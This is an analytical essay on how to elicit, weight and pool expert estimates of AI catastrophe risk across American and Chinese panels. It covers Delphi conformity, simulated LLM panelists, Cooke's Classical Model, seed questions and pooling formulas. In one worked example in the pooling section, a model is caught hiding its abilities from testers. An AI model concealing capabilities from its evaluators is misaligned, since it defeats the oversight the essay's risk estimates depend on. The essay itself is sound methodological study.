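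Discussion is still useful, and most useful for clearing up misunderstandings, such as two experts using different definitions of catastrophe. It can also show which assumptions cause the remaining disagreement. But 22 people is a small group, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Experts with less fixed opinions may be easier to persuade. Even so, governments shouldn't expect a few meetings to produce a shared estimate, and an organiser who promises one will be tempted to push for it.

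### Agreement and conformity

Experts can also move closer together without learning anything. Suppose five of them put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. Nobody offers a new argument, but the organiser tells them that the median is 5%, and each moves halfway towards it to avoid looking extreme. The new answers are 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The median is the same and the range is half as wide, so the panel seems more certain. The mean has also fallen from 13.6% to 9.3%.

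An organiser can test whether experts change their answers because of each other's reasons or because of social pressure. She can show a random half of the experts only the group's numbers, and the other half both the numbers and the reasons. If both halves move equally far, the reasons probably had little effect. She can also ask experts why they changed their answers, or repeat the questions a month later, when any social pressure should have faded.

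Another test is to plant a false number and see whether an expert accepts it. SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity specialist for review. It lowered one of them, the chance that an attacker in control of a network could collect the company's files, from 90% to 25%, and the specialist replied that he didn't expect this step to be much of an obstacle. He objected more mildly to the other two, calling both "a little high". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one expert, and SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false. An exercise between rival governments would need such a warning, since an undisclosed trick could end it.

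Conformity is a particular danger when one country has more experts on the panel, or when its experts are more comfortable in the language of the meeting. The other country's experts may give way without being convinced, or they may unite in defending their position because conceding a point feels like conceding it to a rival. For both reasons, it would be better to hold a round within each country's group before the two groups see each other's answers.

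| Stage | What the experts do | What a change in their answers suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer alone | No change yet; these answers are the basis for comparing the countries |
| 2 | Discuss within their national panel, then answer again in private | Compatriots cleared up a misunderstanding, or persuaded or pressured one another |
| 3 | Read the other panel's anonymous answers and reasons, then answer again | The other panel's numbers or arguments had an effect |
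| 4 | Talk in mixed groups, then give a final answer in private | Talking added something that reading did not |

The national discussion lets experts question the wording in their own language and without a foreign audience. If the American median stays at 5% throughout while the Chinese median falls from 12% to 6% at the second stage, the initial gap probably came from something the Chinese experts resolved among themselves, such as the meaning of a translated term. If the Chinese median drops only at the third stage, the American answers had some influence, and the written reasons may show whether that influence came from an argument.

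The national discussion can also skew answers. People who already lean the same way often become more extreme after talking to one another, and a senior official on a panel may make it clear which answer he expects. Experts give their first answers before any discussion, so those answers largely avoid both problems. Completing four stages also takes a lot of time for busy people. Saeri and colleagues lost a fifth of their experts over three rounds of online questionnaires, so a four-stage exercise may have to include only a few questions.

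### Language models as panelists

Because expert time is scarce, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, note that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. In their version, a language model plays five experts with different backgrounds. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy summarises the answers without saying who gave them, and the simulated experts revise their estimates.

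Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophe risk against the truth, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on known results. They took three sets of cybersecurity tasks on which other researchers had measured the success rates of AI systems, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to predict it from the rest. These panels answered once, without the later rounds. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two leading models in the study, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results.

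The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Each simulated expert gave a range of plausible values, but the true value fell inside it in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these ranges aren't calibrated confidence intervals. For rare catastrophes, a range that is too narrow can mislead more than a poor best guess, because it hides the chance that the risk is much larger.

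The test was also much easier than forecasting a catastrophe. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tasks, the panels' predictions were no longer useful on two of the three sets. The models had relied on information about particular systems, and no comparable record of AI catastrophes exists.

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. They differed most on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. The sea-level study came out in 2019, before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data. The two cyberattack studies came out later and are better evidence.

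SaferAI's own simulated panel had more mixed results. It closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups, so it matched the other less well. On one full risk model, the simulated experts gave substantially lower estimates than the human experts of how much AI would help attackers.

A simulated panel is a particularly poor substitute for a national one. Five characters played by one model share the same training data and errors, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among five people. An American model told to answer as a scientist in Beijing draws on what it has learned about such scientists, mostly from what they and others have published, so it can't reveal opinions they keep to themselves.

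Simulated panels are more promising as a way to test questions. In one of the repeated cybersecurity studies, the model's answers kept differing from the human experts'. Lorenz and Fritz read the model's reasons and found that the question was ambiguous about which conditions to assume. When they clarified it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. Before asking any expert to spend a month on a questionnaire, an organiser could run a simulated panel on its English and Chinese versions and look for questions where the model's reasons differ.

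## Weighting experts by measured performance

After the last round, the organisers must decide how much weight to give each expert's final answer. Equal weighting is the easiest rule to explain and the least likely to offend anyone, but experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered test questions from their own fields. For about three-quarters of those experts, a standard statistical test rejects the claim that their stated probabilities were accurate.

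Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model in the 1980s to make use of differences in experts' measured performance. Experts who do well on seed questions get more weight, and those who do badly may get none.

### How the Classical Model sets the weights

The organisers ask every expert the seed questions along with the questions the elicitation is meant to answer. The seed questions come from the experts' own field, but the experts must not know the answers. The calculation has six steps.

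1. Each expert answers every seed question with a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If her probabilities are accurate, the true values should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).
2. The organisers look up the true values and find the share that fell into each bin, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄).
3. They measure the mismatch between s and p by the relative entropy, I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄). It is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing.
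4. They multiply I by 2n, where n is the number of seeds, and find the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least that large. This is the calibration score. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.
5. They calculate an information score, which rewards narrow answers. For each seed they take the range that covers the true value and every panelist's quantiles, and extend it by 10% at each end. If the expert's four bins take up the fractions r₁ to r₄ of that range, her information is p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄). The score is the average over all seeds.
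6. They multiply the two scores to get her weight. If her calibration score is below a cutoff, her weight is zero.

The organisers then rescale the weights to add up to one and use them to average the experts' distributions. To choose the cutoff, they try each possible value, score the resulting average on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the value that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke needed some cutoff so that, in the long run, an expert scores best by stating the probabilities she really believes.

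### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same ten seed questions. One true value falls below Ana's 5% quantile, four fall in each of her two middle bins, and one falls above her 95% quantile, so her shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Ben's shares are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), so half the true values fall outside the ranges he thought would hold 90% of them.

Ana's relative entropy is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large 83% of the time, so her calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten seed questions, because a perfect match would require 0.5 true values in each outer bin, and counts must be whole numbers. Ben's relative entropy is 0.531, which gives 10.62 and a calibration score of 0.014.

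Ben makes up some of the difference by being more precise. On a typical seed, the panel's extended range runs from 0 to 100. Ana's quantiles are 20, 45 and 70, and Ben's are 35, 45 and 55. Ana's bins take up 20%, 25%, 25% and 30% of the range, so her information is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 2 × 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.37. Ben's is 1.15. Suppose each expert's answers to the other seeds are about as wide as these.

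| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| Share of the weight, no cutoff | 95% | 5% |
| Share of the weight, cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Ben's answers are three times as informative as Ana's, but his calibration score is about 60 times lower, so he gets very little weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate so that an expert could not earn a large weight just by giving very narrow ranges.

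In real panels, performance weighting often gives one expert all the weight. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports calibration scores from about two in a million to 0.76 for 11 experts who assessed the threat an invasive fish poses to Lake Erie. The best cutoff excluded everyone except the expert who scored 0.76, even though two others had a slightly higher product of calibration and information. Leaving out any one of the 15 seed questions didn't change this.

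The carp panel isn't unusual. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tabulates 33 other studies, and in 14 of them the weighted panel also had exactly the same scores as its single best expert, so the other experts had no weight.

### Does it beat equal weighting?

Performance weighting nearly always wins on the seed questions used to set the weights, losing in only one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. This is weak evidence, since a method that picks the people who did best on some questions will naturally look good on the same questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method does on questions not used to set the weights.

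Nobody can check the answers to the questions the panels cared about, so researchers hold back some seed questions, whose answers are known, to test the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the one removed. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, used a different test on 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each. He split each study's seeds into halves, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of that would be 0.0012 if the two methods were equally good. This calculation treats the two halves of each study as independent, although they share the same experts.

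Cooke also argued that removing one seed at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often, so the two deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast for the missing toss becomes 68% heads. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted forecast always favours the wrong result. Over ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that a constant 50% forecast would.

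The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much of Clemen's result came from this bias. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng also removed seed questions one at a time. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting in an analysis of 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended it to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from those in the original studies, and that nobody has reported checking their code against the standard software.

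Later tests used every possible split, or every split of a given size.

| Test | Seeds used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weighting won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 (two comparisons per study) |
| Justin Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible subset | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 |

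The tests overlap, since the 49 studies in the last row extend the 33 in the row above. Cooke, who invented the method, is an author of three of the five. But the data are public, and the results are consistent in direction.

For AI risk, the size and kind of performance weighting's advantage matter more than how often it wins. In the latest test, the equally weighted panels were better calibrated on the hidden seed questions than the performance-weighted ones, with average scores of 0.54 and 0.43. Performance weighting won because its ranges were much narrower. Colson and Cooke found that it gave about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to a 90% range half as wide. An engineer choosing the thickness of a dam may accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for narrower ranges, but a government worried about an extreme outcome has less reason to, because ranges that are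 too narrow may leave that outcome out.

Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weighting improves single best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted panels, and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted panels that averaged whole distributions. So averaging whole distributions instead of medians cut the typical error by nearly a third, and weighting by performance cut the remaining error by only about 12%. The 12% is probably an overestimate, because the weights seem to come from the same questions used to measure the errors.

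### Are the differences between experts real?

Cooke and colleagues tested whether low scores reflect only a bad day or an unlucky set of questions, as a defender of equal weighting can argue. For each study, they randomly shuffled the panel's answers to each seed question 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who combined different people's answers. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones.

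In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of panels created by randomly shuffling answers among the experts. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are better calibrated than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences may be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

It is harder to identify the better experts with a few questions. If one of the three low values that Ben missed had fallen a little above his median, his calibration score would have been 0.10, seven times as high. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When they calculated the weights using every possible group of 13 seed questions, eight experts got some weight at least once, and seven of those eight got no weight with some groups and all of it with others.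 They acknowledge that their tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

Seed questions can also be less informative than they look, because one surprise can affect several of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the example of the same indicator measured in several regions. If a common cause raises the indicator in every region, an expert who was wrong about that cause misses on every question. The usual formula treats these misses as independent errors. With that formula, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them in Calleo's simulations.

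Calleo corrects for this by estimating how many independent seeds would carry the same information as the full set. In three studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though these figures depend on assumptions about how the seeds are related. If Ana and Ben's ten seeds are equivalent to five independent ones, the simplest version of this correction raises Ben's calibration score from 0.014 to 0.15 and his share of the weight from 5% to about 33%.

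### What could serve as seeds for AI catastrophe

Ideally, the seed questions used to score experts would be about past AI catastrophes, but there have been none. Organisers have to use questions on related topics and hope that experts who answer them well also judge AI catastrophe risk well.

| Possible seed | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the next public AI model on a new hacking test | Within months | Measures what a model can do, not who gets hurt |
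| Number of serious AI incidents reported to regulators next year | After a year | Depends on each country's reporting rules |
| Unpublished results of past safety tests | Immediately | Staff of the company that ran them may already know |
| Ransomware payments in the last quarter | Within months | Relevant only to cyberattacks |

Seed questions are easier to find when an elicitation splits a catastrophe into steps, as SaferAI's models do. An expert who will estimate how often criminals break into company networks can first answer questions about break-ins that security firms have counted but not yet published. No such figures exist for the later steps in a chain that ends with millions of deaths.

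Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record on ordinary events reveals little about how well someone estimates tiny risks. Even good seed questions don't overcome this objection, because the rarest outcome the Classical Model tests is one that should happen one time in 20.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence so far on whether forecasting skill carries over. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, on topics including AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

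| AI outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
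| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Using these four questions as seeds would give the domain experts more weight and move the panel's estimate of extinction risk towards their higher figure. On all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so using the full set would give no reason to favour either. The choice of seeds would therefore affect the extinction estimate, and anyone who knew both groups' views could choose seeds that moved it in the direction they wanted.

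The four AI questions are also a clear case of Calleo's problem. The unexpectedly fast improvement of large language models decided all of them, so the four results may reflect only one surprise.

The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk, both for AI and for the other dangers. This removes one reason to expect performance weights to shift the estimate in a particular direction, and the weights might only add noise.

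The noise could be large. Suppose the experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier calculation of panel size, and that skill on the seed questions is unrelated to skill at judging catastrophe. The average of 50 equally weighted experts then has a standard error of 0.28. If the Classical Model puts all the weight on two of them, which in this case amounts to picking two at random, the standard error is 1.41.

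Seed questions about AI also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

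This is a real error, but it would make a poor seed question because an expert's weight on a panel about catastrophe shouldn't depend on one or two programming puzzles. A reader commented on the Institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and the previous leaders had together solved three of the 15.

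More tournament questions will have answers in 2030, and some are closer to the subject of AI catastrophe risk. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The question would be useful for comparing the two groups' accuracy, but its answer depends on Bostrom's judgement alone.

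### Reciprocal scoring

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the participant's score depended on how close those predictions were.

The method needs no seed questions. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to estimate the truth, an expert can best predict their answers by thinking hard about the truth herself. An expert who writes down whatever suits her politics will predict them badly.

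But reciprocal scoring can also reward participants for knowing what people in their field usually say, even if the common view is wrong. Suppose a biologist has good private reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects everyone else to say 1%. She earns the best score by predicting 1%, and someone who shares the common view does as well without any special knowledge.

Weighting forecasters by these scores would have greatly lowered the tournament's risk estimates. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters with the best scores gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters.

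The organisers could ask panels from rival countries to predict each other's answers. This would show how well the experts understand one another, but using the results to weight the experts has a serious flaw. If Chinese experts give cautious answers to avoid trouble with their government, the Americans who score best will be those who guess the cautious answers. The same would be true of Chinese experts predicting the answers of Americans who follow their employer's line.

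### Seeds drawn from one country

Experts know more about their own country. An American security specialist has a good sense of how many hospitals in Ohio were hit by ransomware, but is more likely to give too narrow a range for the number of factories hit in Guangdong. The reverse is true of a Chinese specialist. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects the weights in an international panel, but the weighting formulas show how bad the effect could be.

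Suppose an American panel and a Chinese panel are the same size and equally good. Each expert's 90% ranges contain the true value nine times in ten for questions about her own country, but only half the time for questions about the other country. The organisers use ten seed questions, eight of them based on American data because it was easier to get. A typical American expert then misses about two of the ten and a typical Chinese expert about four. If the true values they miss fall equally often above and below their ranges, their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.10. With equal information scores, the American panel gets 89% of the weight.

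Adding more seed questions of the same kind makes the imbalance worse. With 20 seed questions, 16 of them about America, typical scores are 0.62 for the American experts and 0.006 for the Chinese experts, and the American panel gets 99% of the weight. The extra questions make the test better at detecting that the Chinese experts don't know America well, which was already clear. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove the Chinese experts.

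Balanced seed questions solve this in the example, since everyone then misses three in ten. In practice, using equal numbers of questions from each country is not enough. One country's questions may be harder, or its official statistics may be unreliable, so that experts lose points for giving the right answer. A government could also leak the answers to its own experts.

To keep the seed questions fair to both countries, each side could propose half of them and reject a limited number of the other's. An institution in a third country could collect the true values and keep them secret until everyone has answered. Before the exercise, the organisers could try the seeds on experts from both countries who aren't on the panels, and replace any that one side finds much harder. They shouldn't drop seeds after seeing the panels' answers, because every deletion would favour some experts over others.

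Seeds that belong to neither country avoid some of these problems. The organisers could give a public AI model a new test in a neutral laboratory and ask both panels to predict the score. But most public models come from American or Chinese companies, whose staff would have an advantage. Such seeds would also tend to be correlated, because they would depend on the pace of AI progress. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

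### Weighting within panels or across them

The organisers can apply the Classical Model to all the experts at once, or separately within each national panel. In the second case, they combine each panel's answers using weights calculated within that panel, then combine the panels' results using fixed weights, such as half each.

Suppose every American expert in the example above puts some risk at 2% and every Chinese expert puts it at 8%.

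| Rule | American share | Chinese share | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Weights across panels, 10 seeds | 89% | 11% | 2.7% |
| Weights across panels, 20 seeds | 99% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Weights within panels, half each | 50% | 50% | 5% |

When experts are weighted only within their own country's panel, American experts can answer American seed questions and Chinese experts Chinese ones, because the scores only have to rank people against their compatriots. The questions therefore don't need to be fair to both countries. But the organisers don't learn which panel is better. If one country sends competent scientists and the other sends loyal, wildly overconfident officials, fixed equal shares still give the officials half the weight in the combined result.

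Weighting across panels would catch this if the seed questions were fair, but it would also be more likely to leave one country's experts with no weight. Cooke and colleagues found that the method's advantage over equal weighting was largest when a single expert got all the weight. In those studies, its combined score (calibration multiplied by information) was about twice that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the others. So the method tends to do best in the cases where one government would learn that none of its experts had counted, an outcome that Beijing or Washington would probably not accept.

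Fixed shares are therefore the better choice for an exercise meant to influence governments, at least until somebody shows that performance on seed questions about AI predicts good judgement about AI catastrophe. The organisers can still publish the result that performance weighting across panels would have given. The dispute doesn't matter if the two results are close, and if they are far apart, readers can look at the seed questions and decide whether the difference reflects skill or home advantage.

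Weighting within panels can still give one expert nearly all of a country's weight, especially if the panels are small. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall, who has used the Classical Model more than most, prefers to set the cutoff low enough that every expert gets some weight. Cooke notes that this isn't quite consistent with the theory behind the scores but has worked well in practice. A low cutoff would do little for Ben, who would still have only 5%. The organisers could also cap each expert's share at, say, 20% of a panel, but they would have to agree on the cap before anyone answered a seed question.

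## Combining the answers into one figure, or leaving them apart

After the organisers decide how much weight to give each expert, they still need a formula to combine the answers into one number. Estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ so much that the choice of formula can matter as much as the weights.

Suppose countries A and B agree to stop any AI project if their experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe above 2%. For one project, every expert on A's panel says 5% and every expert on B's panel says 0.5%. Real panels are never this uniform, but a tenfold gap is only a little wider than the one between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

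### Three formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. If each panel gets half the weight, the linear pool is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or 2.75%.

The log-odds pool averages the experts' log-odds and turns the result back into a probability:

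L = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

P = e^L / (1 + e^L)

Panel A's log-odds are −2.94 and panel B's are −5.29. The average is −4.12, which is a probability of 1.6%.

The median is the answer with half the weight on either side of it. If each panel has equal weight, any number between 0.5% and 5% is a median, and the convention is to report the midpoint, 2.75%.

Now suppose the organisers recruited eight experts from A and two from B, and count them one by one.

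| | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per panel | 2.75% | 1.6% | 2.75% |
| Eight experts from A, two from B | 4.1% | 3.2% | 5% |

Only one of the six results, the log-odds pool with equal weight for each panel, is below the 2% limit and would let the project go ahead. The experts' estimates are the same in all six. The linear pool is above the limit whenever panel A has more than a third of the weight, while the log-odds pool is above it only when A has more than about 60%. If A's weight is between those two figures, whether the project goes ahead depends only on which pool the organisers use.

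The median is the least stable of the three here. If all experts had equal weight and one panel had one more expert than the other, the median would rise to 5% or fall to 0.5%.

### One extreme answer

Suppose each panel has five experts, and one member of panel B breaks with her colleagues.

| Her answer | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, like her colleagues | 2.75% | 1.6% | 2.75% |
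| 90% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5% |
| One in a million | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.75% |
| Zero | 2.7% | 0% | 2.75% |

One very high answer can dominate the linear pool, and one very low answer can dominate the log-odds pool. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so if one expert answers zero, the log-odds pool gives zero whatever the others answer. Organisers can replace zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number they pick.

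The choice of pool affects what a government can gain by pressuring its experts. Suppose the panels have equal weight and panel B's government wants the project to go ahead. Under the linear pool it cannot get the combined figure below the limit, because panel A's 5% keeps that figure at 2.5% or more even if everyone on panel B says zero. Under the log-odds pool, panel B can always get below the limit by answering low enough. If panel A's government wants to stop the project and panel B stays at 0.5%, panel A has to answer 3.5% to reach the limit under the linear pool, but about 7.7% under the log-odds pool. The linear pool is therefore safer against governments that play down the risk, and the log-odds pool is safer against governments that exaggerate it to hold back a rival.

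Manipulation aside, the better formula depends on why the experts disagree. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell whom to trust. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance is 5.5%, which is what the linear pool gives. The log-odds pool gives 3.2%, which makes more sense if both estimates are rough readings of the same evidence, because errors in small probabilities tend to be proportional. Someone who ought to say 1% is about as likely to say 0.3% as 3%.

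In the two-panel example, random error can't explain the gap, because it would also have scattered the answers within each panel. The panels probably rely on different assumptions about AI, and one set may be right, which favours the linear pool.

### New evidence before or after pooling

Suppose a laboratory then catches the project's model hiding its abilities from testers, and all the experts agree that this finding is 20 times as likely if the project would end in catastrophe as if it wouldn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each expert should multiply her odds of catastrophe by 20. Panel A's estimate rises to 51% and panel B's to 9%.

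If the organisers take a linear pool of these new answers, with equal weight per panel, they get 30%. If they had pooled the old answers first and then applied the finding to the resulting 2.75%, they would have got 36%. The log-odds pool gives 24.5% in either order, because multiplying the odds by 20 adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The median also has it when the number of experts is odd, because the evidence doesn't change the experts' order, so the same person stays in the middle.

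With some pooling formulas, the combined figure depends on whether experts learn a fact before or after their answers are pooled. Dietrich and List (2014) warn in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that someone could influence the result of such a formula by choosing when to disclose a relevant fact. For example, a government that knew about a laboratory's finding could release it just before the pooling or hold it back until afterwards.

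Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, partly defend the linear pool. They imagine two equally good judges of horses, one who thought a particular horse very likely to have won yesterday's race and one who thought it very unlikely. Once they learn that the horse won, the first judge has earned some extra trust. Pooling before updating has the same effect as pooling afterwards with more weight on that judge. In the AI example, panel A thought a finding like the laboratory's was 1.8 times as likely as panel B did, and the organisers would get the same 36% by pooling the new answers with 64% of the weight on panel A.

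For a limit of 2%, it hardly matters whether the estimates are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. If a reassuring test cut everyone's odds by 30%, the linear pool would be 1.95% in one order and 1.94% in the other. The difference becomes large only when the evidence is strong enough to push some estimates into the tens of percent, and by then the project is far over the limit. A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the experts agree on what the new evidence means. American and Chinese experts might disagree about whether the model was hiding anything, and then no formula makes the order irrelevant.

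### Splitting the question

The log-odds pool has a different fault, which matters more at low probabilities. Suppose the organisers ask separately about catastrophes caused by an engineered pathogen and by loss of control, and the panels' totals are still 5% and 0.5%.

| | Pathogen | Loss of control | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 4.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| Panel B | 0.05% | 0.45% | 99.5% |
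| Linear pool | 2.3% | 0.5% | 97.25% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

With more than two outcomes, the log-odds pool multiplies the panels' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root (for two equally weighted panels), and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Under this method, the two kinds of catastrophe total just under 1%, compared with 1.6% when the organisers asked one question. The linear pool still totals 2.75%. The log-odds total falls because the panels disagree about which kind of catastrophe is more likely. It would stay at 1.6% if both panels split their totals in the same proportions.

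A negotiator who wanted a lower figure could therefore ask for a longer list of catastrophes. Dietrich and List explain that this would not work with the linear pool. It is the only formula under which the result for an event depends solely on the experts' probabilities for that event and matches their answer whenever they all agree.

An organiser might reasonably want to give biologists more weight on pathogens and computer scientists more weight on loss of control. But if an expert's weight changes from question to question, the pooled probabilities for the separate outcomes may no longer add up to 100%.

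According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no pooling formula can always give the same answer both when the organisers split the question differently and when new evidence arrives after pooling rather than before. Some statisticians don't think this is a problem, since a pooled figure is nobody's actual belief and need not behave like one. But a government looking for grounds to reject the result could still cite the inconsistency.

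The linear pool can also understate the chance of an attack that is split into steps, because multiplying averages gives too low a total, as it did for companies with weak and strong defences. Suppose panel A gives each of three steps a 60% chance and panel B gives each 20%. If the organisers pool each step first, the whole attack has a 6.4% chance, but if they pool the panels' totals, it has an 11.2% chance. When the panels disagree because of different underlying assumptions, it is better to calculate each panel's total before pooling.

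Experts also sometimes give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 97% chance of none. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that the linear pool usually keeps these errors, while the log-odds pool removes them when it rescales. Organisers who use the linear pool should ask the experts to correct their answers first.

### Extremising

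All three formulas produce a compromise between the experts, which can be wrong even when the experts agree. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. That is also the right answer for the pair if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the pair has seen two heads and the right answer is 3/4.

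Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that this improved the accuracy of combined forecasts of international events. They give two reasons for extremising. First, random errors pull an average towards 50%, because someone who should say 99% can err much further downwards than upwards. This mostly affects the linear pool, not the median or the log-odds pool. Second, forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence give cautious answers. Since each lacks different evidence, the group as a whole can be more confident than any one member.

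In the two-panel example, multiplying the log-odds pool's −4.12 by 1.5 gives −6.18, a probability of about 0.2%. That is less than half the estimate from panel B, the more optimistic panel.

For rare events, 50% may be the wrong number to move a forecast away from. Baron and colleagues assume that forecasters who lack information shift their answers towards 50%, which is reasonable for an election between two candidates. But someone who knows nothing about a particular AI project wouldn't start by giving it an even chance of causing a catastrophe. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving the forecast away from the base rate, meaning how often such events happen in general. Since there has never been an AI catastrophe, nobody knows that rate, and the adjusted forecast depends heavily on it.

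| Starting point | Log-odds pool after extremising by 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% |

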